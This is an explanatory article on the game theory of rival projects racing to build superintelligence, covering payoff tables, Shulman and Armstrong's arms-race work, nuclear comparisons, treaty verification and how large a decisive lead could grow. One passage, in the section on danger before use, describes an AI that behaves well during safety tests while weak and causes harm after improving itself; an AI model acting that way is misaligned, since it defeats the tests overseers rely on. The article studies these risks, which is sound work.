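# Singularity game theory: how rival projects to build superintelligence would interact

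## What is singularity game theory?

Singularity game theory is the study of how rival projects to build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost every kind of work, would interact. A project can be a company, a state or a team. In the simplest case, two projects each believe that whichever finishes first could overpower the other, and each can finish sooner by skipping precautions. But every skipped precaution raises the chance that the finished AI causes a catastrophe that would harm both projects and everyone else. A project that slows down to be careful may let its rival finish first, but if neither slows down, both run a risk they would rather have avoided.

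"Singularity game theory" is a descriptive name, not an established technical term. Carl Shulman and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, who worked on the problem between about 2008 and 2013, wrote of "arms races" and "intelligence explosions". They used game theory to analyze a race to build machines that design better machines, an idea they took from older speculation.

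### Players, payoffs and equilibria

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field as the study of how the choices of rational players combine to produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. A player is anyone whose choices affect the result, such as a company deciding how long to test its next system. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one player. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assigns a project a payoff of 1 for building a successful AI and 0 for a disaster.

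A best response is the choice that gives a player the best outcome, given what the other players choose. For example, if a rival is certain to skip six months of testing, a project's best response may be to skip it too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is making a best response, so no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Two projects that both skip testing are in equilibrium if either would just lose the race by testing alone, even if skipping is bad for everyone.

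As an example with invented numbers, suppose that each of two projects can be careful or hasty. A careful project always builds a safe AI. A hasty project always beats a careful one, but its AI sometimes causes a disaster. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. Each project values its own safe AI at 1, a safe AI in the rival's hands at 0.5, and a disaster at 0. Two careful projects can then each expect 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5. The other payoffs depend on how likely a hasty project's AI is to cause a disaster.

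| This project | Its rival | Expected payoff if haste carries a 10% risk of disaster | Expected payoff if haste carries a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Hasty | Careful | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Careful | Hasty | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 0.675 | 0.45 |

With a 10% risk, each project does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Its expected payoff is 0.90 rather than 0.75 if the rival is careful, and 0.675 rather than 0.45 if the rival hurries. So both projects hurry and each expects 0.675, although each would expect 0.75 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting (here, hurrying) whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

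With a 40% risk, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other will not. Against a careful rival, haste now yields 0.60 and care 0.75, so a project that expects its rival to take care will do the same. Against a hasty rival, haste is still the better choice. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. A stag hunt has two equilibria, one where everyone cooperates and one where nobody does, and the players' expectations of one another determine which they reach.

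In a stag hunt, good evidence that the rival is being careful may be enough to keep a project careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, a project that sees the same evidence learns only that it can win by hurrying, so policy has to change the payoffs or remove the option to hurry. Writers on AI races have tended to use the prisoner's dilemma. In a passage from his book *Singularity Rising*, which he posted in the discussion of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, the economist James Miller wrote that rival nations might rush ahead even though they understood that haste could destroy the world, and that the dilemma might defeat every attempt at agreement. He may be right, but in the table the dilemma arises when the danger is smaller, and nobody has measured the real danger.

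The payoffs also depend on how much each side minds losing. If a project values its rival's safe AI at 1 instead of 0.5, it no longer minds who wins, and haste never has a higher payoff than care in either column. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, says there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won.

In economics, an externality is a harm or benefit that one player's choice causes to others and that the player does not count in its own payoff. In the 10% column, a project that turns hasty against a careful rival raises its own payoff by 0.15 and lowers the rival's by 0.30. A disaster would also harm everyone outside the two projects, whom the table leaves out. In a 2011 extended abstract on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong identify this as the underlying problem, because an accident would threaten all of humanity while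 the benefits of being first would go to the winner.

What the players know also matters. Projects' progress is private information if they keep the test results of their unreleased models to themselves, and public if they all publish them. Armstrong and colleagues study both situations and a third, in which projects do not know even their own capability. They thought this third situation was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew their staff and funding but not how hard the problem would be.

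### Intelligence explosion and decisive advantage

Firms in an ordinary technology race also compete for a prize, but they do not usually expect the winner to overpower them. Two further ideas explain why a race to build superintelligence might be different.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability once AI systems do the work of improving AI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better and better systems. Shulman and Armstrong treat "singularity" as another name for the explosion, whereas *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* uses the word only for the end state an explosion would lead to.

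Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. It comes from a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, and those enlarge the workforce again. But ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues use *r* for the balance between these two effects once AI does all the research. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. They cite Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* are between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If *r* held at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year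 and a half of full automation.

That condition is far from certain. The estimates come from limited data, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the computing power needed for experiments, tasks that resist automation and training runs that last months could each hold the loop back. Still, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% over the spring and summer of 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the version of the loop that already operates from an explosion, which would require a loop strong enough to speed up progress even if computing power and human staff did not grow. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet raised research productivity that far, though newer systems are probably getting close. Their co-authors include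 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies that compete to automate this work.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one project to overpower all its rivals, including nuclear-armed states. A modest edge in any one technology would not be enough because, as Shulman and Armstrong point out, a state with slightly worse drones can still use its older weapons to deter an attack. They think AI might provide a large enough lead because, if an intelligence explosion made progress fast enough, a rival only a few months behind could be many generations of technology behind. Chan and colleagues also think that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but they are more cautious, because experiments and supply chains take time even for a superhuman AI, and because the spread of technology to rivals could preserve a balance of power.

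Much of what follows depends on this second idea. If no lead could be decisive, finishing second would be a setback like those companies and states often survive, and projects would be less tempted to cut precautions. But projects act on what they believe, so a false belief that the winner will take all can produce the same haste as a true one.

### Carl Shulman and the two institutes

Shulman has a philosophy degree from Harvard and attended New York University School of Law. According to LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI risk, he also worked at a law firm and at the hedge fund Clarium Capital Management. He became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that had been renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by 2013. In early 2012 he was director of careers research at 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, and he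 was no longer a research fellow when MIRI announced the 2013 race model.

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the race model as a technical report. Shulman's frequent co-author, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked there. The two institutes belonged to the same small intellectual community. *So You Want to Save the World*, an essay from that community, recommended both to donors for their work on the technical problems that people had to solve before superintelligence arrived.

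Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* makes it possible to date most of the relevant work:

- **November 2008.** Two guest posts on the blog Overcoming Bias about brain emulations, meaning software copies of human brains. They formed part of a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which MIRI (2013) later published as a book.
- **July 2009.** Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, a conference paper on how AI differs from nuclear weapons as an object of arms control.
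- **2010.** "Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity", with Anders Sandberg; "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence", with Joshua Fox; and "Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms", on pressures that would push emulations towards closer coordination.
- **2011.** The extended abstract with Stuart Armstrong on AI arms races.
- **December 2012.** A talk on whether people could use untrustworthy brain emulations to make trustworthy ones.
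- **October 2013.** *Racing to the Precipice*, with Armstrong and Bostrom, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016.

Most of these are short. The 2009 paper has fewer than 2,000 words, and the race model paper has eight pages. Shulman has kept returning to the subject. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained why he does not support AI companies voluntarily pausing their research, though he sees a stronger case for binding international controls as the critical period approaches.

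### The style of analysis

Arguments in this work typically involve very few players and state their payoffs explicitly. *Racing to the Precipice* reduces each project to its capability, its level of precaution and its hostility to the other teams. Armstrong and colleagues list what they left out, including varying hostility between teams and uncertainty about how safe each team is, and say that the simple version is enough for useful insights. Because the models are so simple, a reader can find the assumption that produces a conclusion and change it, but the numbers a model yields are not forecasts.

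Researchers can check the mathematical models against history, usually the nuclear arms race. Shulman and Armstrong are at least as interested in where this comparison fails as in where it holds.

Unlike most writing on arms races, the work examines how AI could change the moves available to the players. Arms controllers normally take the means of inspection and punishment as given. Shulman and Armstrong consider an early AI system that gives its owner a decisive advantage, which the owner uses to enforce safety rules on everyone else. They also consider a state that secretly breaks a treaty and emerges from its own intelligence explosion too strong to punish. In both cases, a player's early choice determines which moves are available later, and a two-by-two table cannot show that.

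The early papers were less settled about who the players are. Shulman and Armstrong wrote mainly about states. When their abstract appeared online, a reader asked whether they should also consider a corporate arms race, and suggested IBM as a possible competitor. Companies now build the leading systems, but researchers still treat states as players too. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, covers competition chiefly between the United States and China. Who the players are affects the analysis, because two companies in one country can merge or sign a contract that a court will enforce, while no court has that power over two nuclear-armed states.

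## How would an AI race differ from the nuclear arms race?

By 2009, several writers had called for rules to slow AI research, so that people would have time to make intelligent machines safe. Some who expected an intelligence explosion replied that rules would fail because countries would compete, just as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had failed. Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* describes differences between human-level software and nuclear weapons that weaken this analogy.

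Shulman and Armstrong argued in 2011 that a race to an intelligence explosion might differ from the nuclear arms race in three ways: a small lead could produce an enormous military disparity, the research itself could cause a catastrophe, and a treaty would be harder to verify and enforce.

### What a lead is worth

The United States tested its first nuclear bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The gaps between these tests ranged from three to eight years, and two of the countries had help. Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb, and Britain had formally taken part in it. Without that help, the American monopoly might have lasted longer than four years.

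Shulman and Armstrong use these dates to argue that one state could plausibly reach an intelligence explosion months or years before its rivals. To keep its nuclear monopoly after 1949, the United States would have had to stop the Soviet programme, which would have consumed vast resources and killed many people. They argue that if an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, the leader could keep its monopoly with far fewer resources and deaths.

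The nuclear record supports only the first part of this argument. Great powers can be years apart on a major secret project, but the record contains no case in which the leader's progress accelerated during the gap. Soviet espionage is also evidence against a lasting lead. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that a superintelligence project would be at least as hard to protect from spies as the Manhattan Project. A thief might also gain more, because the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium after obtaining American designs, whereas anyone who copied a finished AI system would need only enough computers to run it.

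Shulman and Armstrong accept that the outcome depends on whether the leader's technology grows faster than it spreads, which analysts have not settled. The 2025 essays from Perry World House and RAND consider whether human-level AI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive capabilities to more actors.

### Danger before anyone uses the technology

A nuclear weapon does most of its harm when someone decides to use it. However, the Manhattan Project's scientists considered whether a test alone could kill everyone by starting a chain reaction that would burn through the atmosphere. Their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and the test went ahead. A more formal analysis in 1946 supported this conclusion, but Shulman and Armstrong point out that it came after the tests, too late to protect anyone if the first calculations had been wrong.

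Shulman and Armstrong treat this story as only weak evidence that governments will gamble with the world to win a race. The scientists thought the danger was tiny, so the episode shows little about whether leaders would delay a decisive weapon if their own experts thought the danger was substantial.

With AI, many scholars do think so. Shulman and Armstrong rely on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and a good defence against attack. An AI system could therefore come into conflict with people without any built-in hostility to them. It might also behave well during safety tests, while it was weak, and cause harm only after it had improved itself. If so, passing the tests would be poor evidence of safety. The argument describes how such systems would probably behave, but AI researchers have no calculation like the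 physicists' for estimating how large the danger is.

Shulman and Armstrong think people could very probably avoid these dangers with plenty of time and a careful, centralized effort, but a race would take away the time. Extra computing power, for example, lets a project run its AI systems faster or run more copies of them, which speeds up research but leaves people unable to supervise the work in detail. Systems that make decisions at that speed also need very general decision procedures, which are harder to predict.

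States that are most optimistic about the danger, or most careless about it, would also be more likely to take the lead in a race. So the first state to reach an intelligence explosion may well be one that underestimates the risk, even if most states judge it correctly.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further and claims that states will race even if a catastrophe is likely, because they fear a rival's victory more. But this follows only if a government thinks defeat is about as bad as extinction. A government that prefers defeat to extinction has a reason to stop once the danger is high enough, provided it trusts its rival to stop too.

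### Verification and enforcement

The United States detected the 1949 Soviet nuclear test because American and British weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive particles from the explosion in Kazakhstan. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that some senior American officials still refused to believe the result until they saw supporting intelligence. According to the article, AI is unlikely to have an equivalent of those filters, since a breakthrough in a laboratory releases nothing into the atmosphere.

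The superpowers later built a more regular system of verification. The Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* describes how the United States and Russia verified New START, a treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons, by using satellites and other remote sensors, exchanging data and inspecting sites in person. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* credits reliable counts of warheads and launchers with helping to prevent war, and argues that the United States and China have no such certainty about each other today. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that enough inspections to cover every warhead, including those in storage, might cost too much and disrupt the host country's operations.

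Shulman and Armstrong thought that an AI treaty would be much harder to check than a nuclear one. Nuclear weapons require rare radioactive materials and large, specialized equipment, which inspectors can look for. AI research, they wrote, needed "only skilled researchers and computing hardware", so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers across a whole country. In the discussion of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a commenter noted that Shulman's 2009 paper had suggested lie detection as a possible way to check compliance, but doubted that governments would tolerate it.

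Late detection would also matter more. Other states can punish a nuclear treaty violation after it happens, but inspectors would have to discover a secret intelligence explosion before it made the violator too strong to punish.

Nuclear arms control is also a lower standard for AI agreements to meet than it may seem. Brian Tomasik, in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, quotes the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was then able to develop. Greenwood thought one treaty might have held back Soviet programmes by limiting the number of warheads on existing missiles. He later judged the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but thought it too restricted one use of a known technology and did not stop development.

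An AI treaty of the kind Shulman and Armstrong had in mind would have to restrain development itself. Tomasik is somewhat encouraged by the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. But those weapons have few peaceful uses, and governments lost little prosperity by giving them up.

### More to gain and more in the way

Shulman and Armstrong conclude that states would gain more from AI arms control than from nuclear arms control. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and existing nuclear powers protect their allies, so other countries can usually tolerate one more nuclear state. An intelligence explosion in any country, however, would expose all the others to an accident or to domination by the winner. Survivors of a nuclear war could also probably rebuild, but an AI that killed billions would be unlikely to leave survivors, and a state that monopolized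 the technology might make its own rule permanent.

The obstacles to an agreement are also greater, and verification is only one of them. Ordinary AI research brings large economic and humanitarian benefits, and more advanced systems might improve health and help with problems such as climate change. Voters and governments would be reluctant to give these up because of a danger that seemed distant and hard to predict. Shulman and Armstrong therefore thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of a high near-term risk. They saw more promise in an agreement to develop AI slowly, with strict safety measures and a share of the benefits for every power.

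The larger benefit of an AI treaty would not necessarily overcome the larger obstacles. If a lead in AI can be decisive, everyone gains more from a treaty that prevents a race, but anyone who secretly breaks it also stands to gain more. States must also believe in the danger before they will make sacrifices to avoid it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states would probably accept only less burdensome inspections for AI than they had for nuclear weapons, because AI security was still a low priority for them. It added that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

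### The answer at West Point

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used the term "defeaters" for obstacles that might prevent an intelligence explosion even if people were capable of causing one. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as an energy shortage or a war that destroys the necessary industry. Motivational defeaters arise when people do not want to go ahead, or when someone stops them by legal, financial or military means. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he considered it far from obvious that there would be any.

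Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the United States Army's academy, whether the American military or government would try to prevent the creation of AI more intelligent than people, given the risks. They broadly agreed that it would not, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Using China as an example, Chalmers explained that the American government might regard its own superhuman AI as risky but would regard a Chinese one as far riskier.

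His audience was considering a ban by one country, which would leave its rivals free to continue. Whether their answer is right depends on how much racing adds to the danger and how bad a rival's victory would be. The invented payoffs from the earlier example can illustrate this, with the United States and China as the two projects. If the United States stays out, its expected payoff is the value of a rival's safe AI, 0.5, multiplied by the chance that China's AI is safe. If it races with an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is 0.75 multiplied by the chance that the winner's AI is safe.

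Racing is then the better choice unless it reduces the chance of a safe outcome by more than a third, say from 90% to below 60%. If the United States values a safe Chinese AI at only 0.1, racing remains better until that chance falls to about 16%. The West Point answer is therefore strongest for a government that considers losing the race nearly as bad as disaster.

The same reasoning remains common in American military writing. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that if the United States slows down at all, China could soon overtake it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, calls on the "Free World" both to win the race and to avert the existential risks that would remain even for the winner.

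### Miller's scenarios

In *Singularity Rising*, Miller (2012) explored what a government might do if it took this reasoning seriously. He wrote imaginary speeches by an American president to his generals, and posted several of them in the discussion of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*.

In one speech, the Chinese programme has only twenty software engineers, so American spies have little hope of infiltrating it. The president considers an agreement in which each country would monitor the other's programme. He rejects it because both would cheat by showing inspectors a fake programme while secretly continuing the real one. He orders his own team to proceed quickly.

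In another scenario, the Chinese programme is a few months ahead, but it is large enough for spies to find, and the US president orders his generals to bomb it. He plans to tell China that the American team works in submarines the Chinese military cannot detect, and that China will be treated extremely well after the intelligence explosion if it does not strike back.

In the last speech, the president believes that China is about to activate an AI with a 20% chance of wiping out humanity. He does not know where it is, so he orders an attack on the whole country with a thousand hydrogen bombs. He expects the attack to kill more than a billion people but to give the American team a decade to make its own AI safe.

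These are thought experiments, and they depend on a very fast intelligence explosion. Robin Hanson notes in his book review, *Miller’s Singularity Rising*, that Miller considers only an AI that improves itself to superhuman levels within weeks, days or even hours. Hanson doubts that this is possible, and compares it to a James Bond villain whose few followers on a private island invent better weapons than all the world's arms makers. If progress were slower, the president would have more time to confirm what China was doing and less reason to strike first.

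Miller also described an economic force that a government weapons programme does not face. Private investors might hold back just before an expected intelligence explosion if they thought that people who had not invested would gain or lose as much as investors. That could slow the companies down without a treaty. But he also argued that private firms would do too little to prevent the destruction of the world, because preventing it is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it.

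Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the danger of war is a reason not to race at all. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then a race raises the risk of conflict between great powers. They argue that a race also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI and the project more likely to undermine liberal democracy. They therefore describe the problem as a trust dilemma, which has the structure of a stag hunt, rather than as a prisoner's dilemma.

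Researchers disagree about how an AI race would differ from the nuclear arms race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both sides choose sabotage.

### Data centres

Miller's twenty engineers and the short list of inputs in the 2011 abstract reflect a time when a small team with modest computers seemed able to make the decisive advance. Companies at the frontier now train their systems in very large data centres full of specialized chips, with power and cooling equipment that satellites can see. These sites are too big for a state to hide in a submarine, and they have more in common with the large, specialized equipment of a nuclear programme than Shulman and Armstrong expected.

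This weakens their claim that AI would be much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, at least for the leading projects. Inspectors could start with a limited number of sites instead of every computer in a country. Counting specialized chips would also resemble a familiar task. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists national inventories of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) among the problems that nuclear and AI treaties would share.

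But a satellite image does not show what the chips are doing. The same data centre can answer customers' questions one week and train a more dangerous system the next. Better methods can also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so a later project might repeat the leader's work at a smaller, less visible site. And if AI systems began to improve their own software, an intelligence explosion might start in existing data centres, with no new construction to notice.

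Agreements are easier to check when projects are easy to find, but those projects are also easier to attack. In Miller's scenario, the president could bomb the Chinese programme only because his spies knew where it was.

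## How large a lead would let one project overpower the rest?

The value of second place affects which game the projects are playing. In the first example, each project valued a safe AI controlled by its rival at 0.5, and a 10% risk of disaster produced a prisoner's dilemma. If second place were worth 0.85 instead, two careful projects would each expect 0.925, a project that hurried against a careful rival would expect only 0.90, and the game would be a stag hunt.

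Second place is worth that much only if the loser can still defend itself and will soon have a similar AI. Both conditions depend on the size of the winner's lead.

### Turning months into years

Suppose two projects progress at the same speed, one *t* months ahead of the other. When the leader's AI systems take over its research, its progress becomes *k* times as fast. The rival needs another *t* months to reach the same point. In that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in *k* × *t* months at its old speed.

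| Lead on the calendar | Gap in ordinary progress at 2 times the pace | At 3 times | At 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 14 weeks | 21 weeks | 2.7 years |
| Four months | 8 months | 1 year | 6.7 years |
| Six months | 1 year | 1.5 years | 10 years |
| One year | 2 years | 3 years | 20 years |

The rival then speeds up as well and still reaches each milestone *t* months after the leader, but the leader now makes more progress in those *t* months. At any moment, the technological gap is *t* multiplied by the leader's average speed-up over the last *t* months.

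The gap between the leader and its rivals keeps widening as long as the leader keeps accelerating. Chan and colleagues calculated that the pace of progress might rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. If the pace rose by a constant percentage each month, a rival four months behind would end that period behind by about two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace.

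Theft, trade and slower growth would all shrink the gap. A leader that is six months ahead and works at 20 times the ordinary pace has a lead equal to ten years of work at the ordinary pace. If a rival's spies can copy the leader's systems with a delay of one month, the gap falls to 20 months, although the rival also needs enough computers to run them. If the leader sells access to its AI, and the rival uses it to work five times faster, the rival automates its own research after about five weeks instead of six months, when the gap is two years. If the leader runs out of easy discoveries and falls back to the ordinary pace, the gap shrinks to six months within half a year.

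A leader could reduce theft by guarding its systems closely and stop the trade by selling nothing, but it would then lose the income that pays for its computers.

### The 2008 debate

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one small project could ever gain a large lead. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves a set of tools, uses them to make even better ones, and keeps the results to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

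The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's project. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build ever better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. It had never become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

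According to Hanson, the best competitor's margin grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if each win makes the next one easier. It shrinks if competitors follow shared standards, need one another's products or can learn about one another's work. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information had become easier to copy.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further improvement. He believed this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. The mouse and hypertext system helped Engelbart's engineers but did not make them more intelligent. An AI that improved its own design would be changing the intelligence that made the improvements.

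In his guest post "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", Shulman supposed that a project had learned to run a software copy of a skilled engineer for less than the engineer's wages. The project could then copy its best staff more cheaply than it could hire more people, and only the supply of computers would limit the size of its workforce.

Shulman described the growth that follows with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent improving the design. The hardware, *h*, is the computing power the project owns, and the efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at the rate *h* × *e*, and *e* rises with *s*. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes each doubling take a tenth of the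 time. If efficiency rises more slowly than knowledge, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it rises faster, each takes less time.

Shulman's scenario therefore depended on hardware. A government could give the project a large share of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies. He thought a private firm would probably lose its technology to the state if anyone found out about it. But a firm that stayed hidden could earn money for computers by selling music, games and books over the internet without revealing who had made them.

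Hanson replied that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. A firm that uses its emulations for its own research gives up what others would pay for them, and wealth alone does not make anyone better at finding more wealth. Miller added that a trailing firm could raise all the money it wanted if investors expected it to become profitable. Shulman answered that only the leader could turn money into cheap emulated researchers, so the same investment would buy it far more progress. Selling the emulations would also risk leaking the design.

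Hanson's argument is stronger for companies that want profit than for states that want security. A government that expected a decisive advantage would care little about the lost rent. But Shulman's scenario requires the secret to survive while millions of copies run in server farms across a country, tended by many people.

They also disagreed about whether the technology was special. Hanson saw emulations as one more way to cut costs, no more likely than any other to produce a single winner, and warned that people who expect total war tend to bring it about. Shulman replied that if a winner-take-all technology was in sight, states had to either agree to treaties backed by inspection or trust the leading developer's motives, and he preferred treaties.

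### Spare hardware

Two years later, in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a popular forecast of human-level AI before 2060. The forecast was based on the assumptions that computers would exceed the human brain's processing power within several decades and that suitable software would follow within about two decades. Shulman and Sandberg considered what would happen if the software took much longer.

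Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarized their answer. If the software arrives early, the first human-level AI will need almost all the computing power that its project can afford, so the project can run few extra copies. The supply of new hardware then limits how fast an intelligence explosion can go. If the software arrives late, computers will have improved in the meantime, and the project can run a great many copies at once because of what Sandberg called a "hardware overhang".

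Suppose that the computing power a project can buy doubles every two years. If the software arrives 20 years after the hardware is ready, the project can run about a thousand times as many copies as it could have at the start. It could also use the spare hardware to run each copy faster. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, argued that software-limited AI might think far faster than humans as soon as it existed.

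With a large overhang, *k* jumps to a high value almost immediately, so even a short lead becomes a wide gap. Sandberg expected this to give the first mover strong advantages, create incentives to compromise on safety, and leave little time to make the AI systems docile. Most societies would also be unprepared, because after years of disappointing progress they would not expect a breakthrough.

However, Shulman and Sandberg's reason for expecting software to advance slowly is also partly a reason to doubt a sudden jump. Sandberg noted that a billionfold rise in hardware since 1970 and a twentyfold rise in the number of computer scientists had not made AI radically more intelligent. He thought AI depended on rare insights that come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably could not match 1,000 people working for ten. If so, a million copies of an AI researcher might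 also achieve less than one would expect from their number. Faster copies would help more, but they would still have to wait for experimental results.

AI has so far developed more like the early, hardware-limited case, because the leading companies train their systems with about as much computing power as they can buy. But training a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same data centre can run many copies. Each new model therefore still gives its owner an overhang, though a smaller one.

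### Shulman's later view

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Shulman described an intelligence explosion mainly as a rise in the productivity of AI research. In this view, it begins before AI matches people at everything, because systems that do part of the research already speed up the rest. He compared AI with the chip industry, which had needed ever more researchers to keep improving its products. If extra computing power could supply the extra researchers, progress might keep accelerating. The leader's *k* would then rise gradually from 1, and no single event would warn its rivals.

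In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), Shulman describes a world in which the supply of outstanding AI researchers quickly grows from 10,000 to 10 million or more. Robots then build more robots, power plants and chip factories, until the machine economy doubles every few months. A country that stays out could face rivals with economies 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as large as its own.

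If output doubles every three months, a country that joins six months late has a quarter of the leader's output for as long as both keep growing at that rate. A country that never joins has a tenth of the leader's output after about ten months and a thousandth after two and a half years.

Wiblin objected that extra intelligence might bring sharply diminishing returns. Shulman answered that his argument hardly depended on superhuman intelligence. A country with twice as many skilled workers can produce about twice as much, and AI would let it copy workers as well as machines. Wiblin had also asked why decades of better computers had not already raised economic growth. Shulman answered that computers could do only a small share of the economy's tasks. Each doubling of computing power had brought perhaps a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, and he expected this to rise to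 a full doubling or more as AI became able to replace people.

An industrial lead of this kind would be harder to hide than the secret project Shulman described in 2008. Rivals could see the factories and power plants going up, and would have months to join in or respond.

### Why the leader might not pull away

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the idea of rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail what could stop the growth. Besides a lack of computing power for experiments, training data could run short, and AI might remain poor at judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

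Cunningham and colleagues also show how an acceleration can be temporary. Suppose that running an AI system involves two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. As that process gets cheaper, the other makes up more of the total cost, and further improvements to the first hardly matter. They call the result a "growth spurt". In a race, a leader may therefore open a wide gap and then lose most of it as its rivals make the same easy improvements.

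### How long leads last now

Current data give a rough idea of *t*. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests of language models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks.

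Some of these changes may be noise. GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.3 and 161.0, and the uncertainty range for each is more than ten points wide. A model's time at the top is also an imperfect measure of its company's lead, because a company can overtake its own model. And the index mostly covers released models, so a company that kept its best system for its own researchers could be further ahead than the index shows.

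The race between states looks less close. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, a Chinese model from May 2026, scored about the same on the index as Google's Gemini 3 Pro had six months earlier.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, indicate how quickly a leader's abilities become available to everyone. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Cyber capabilities matter more for overpowering a rival than most of what the four-month average covers, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in those capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026.

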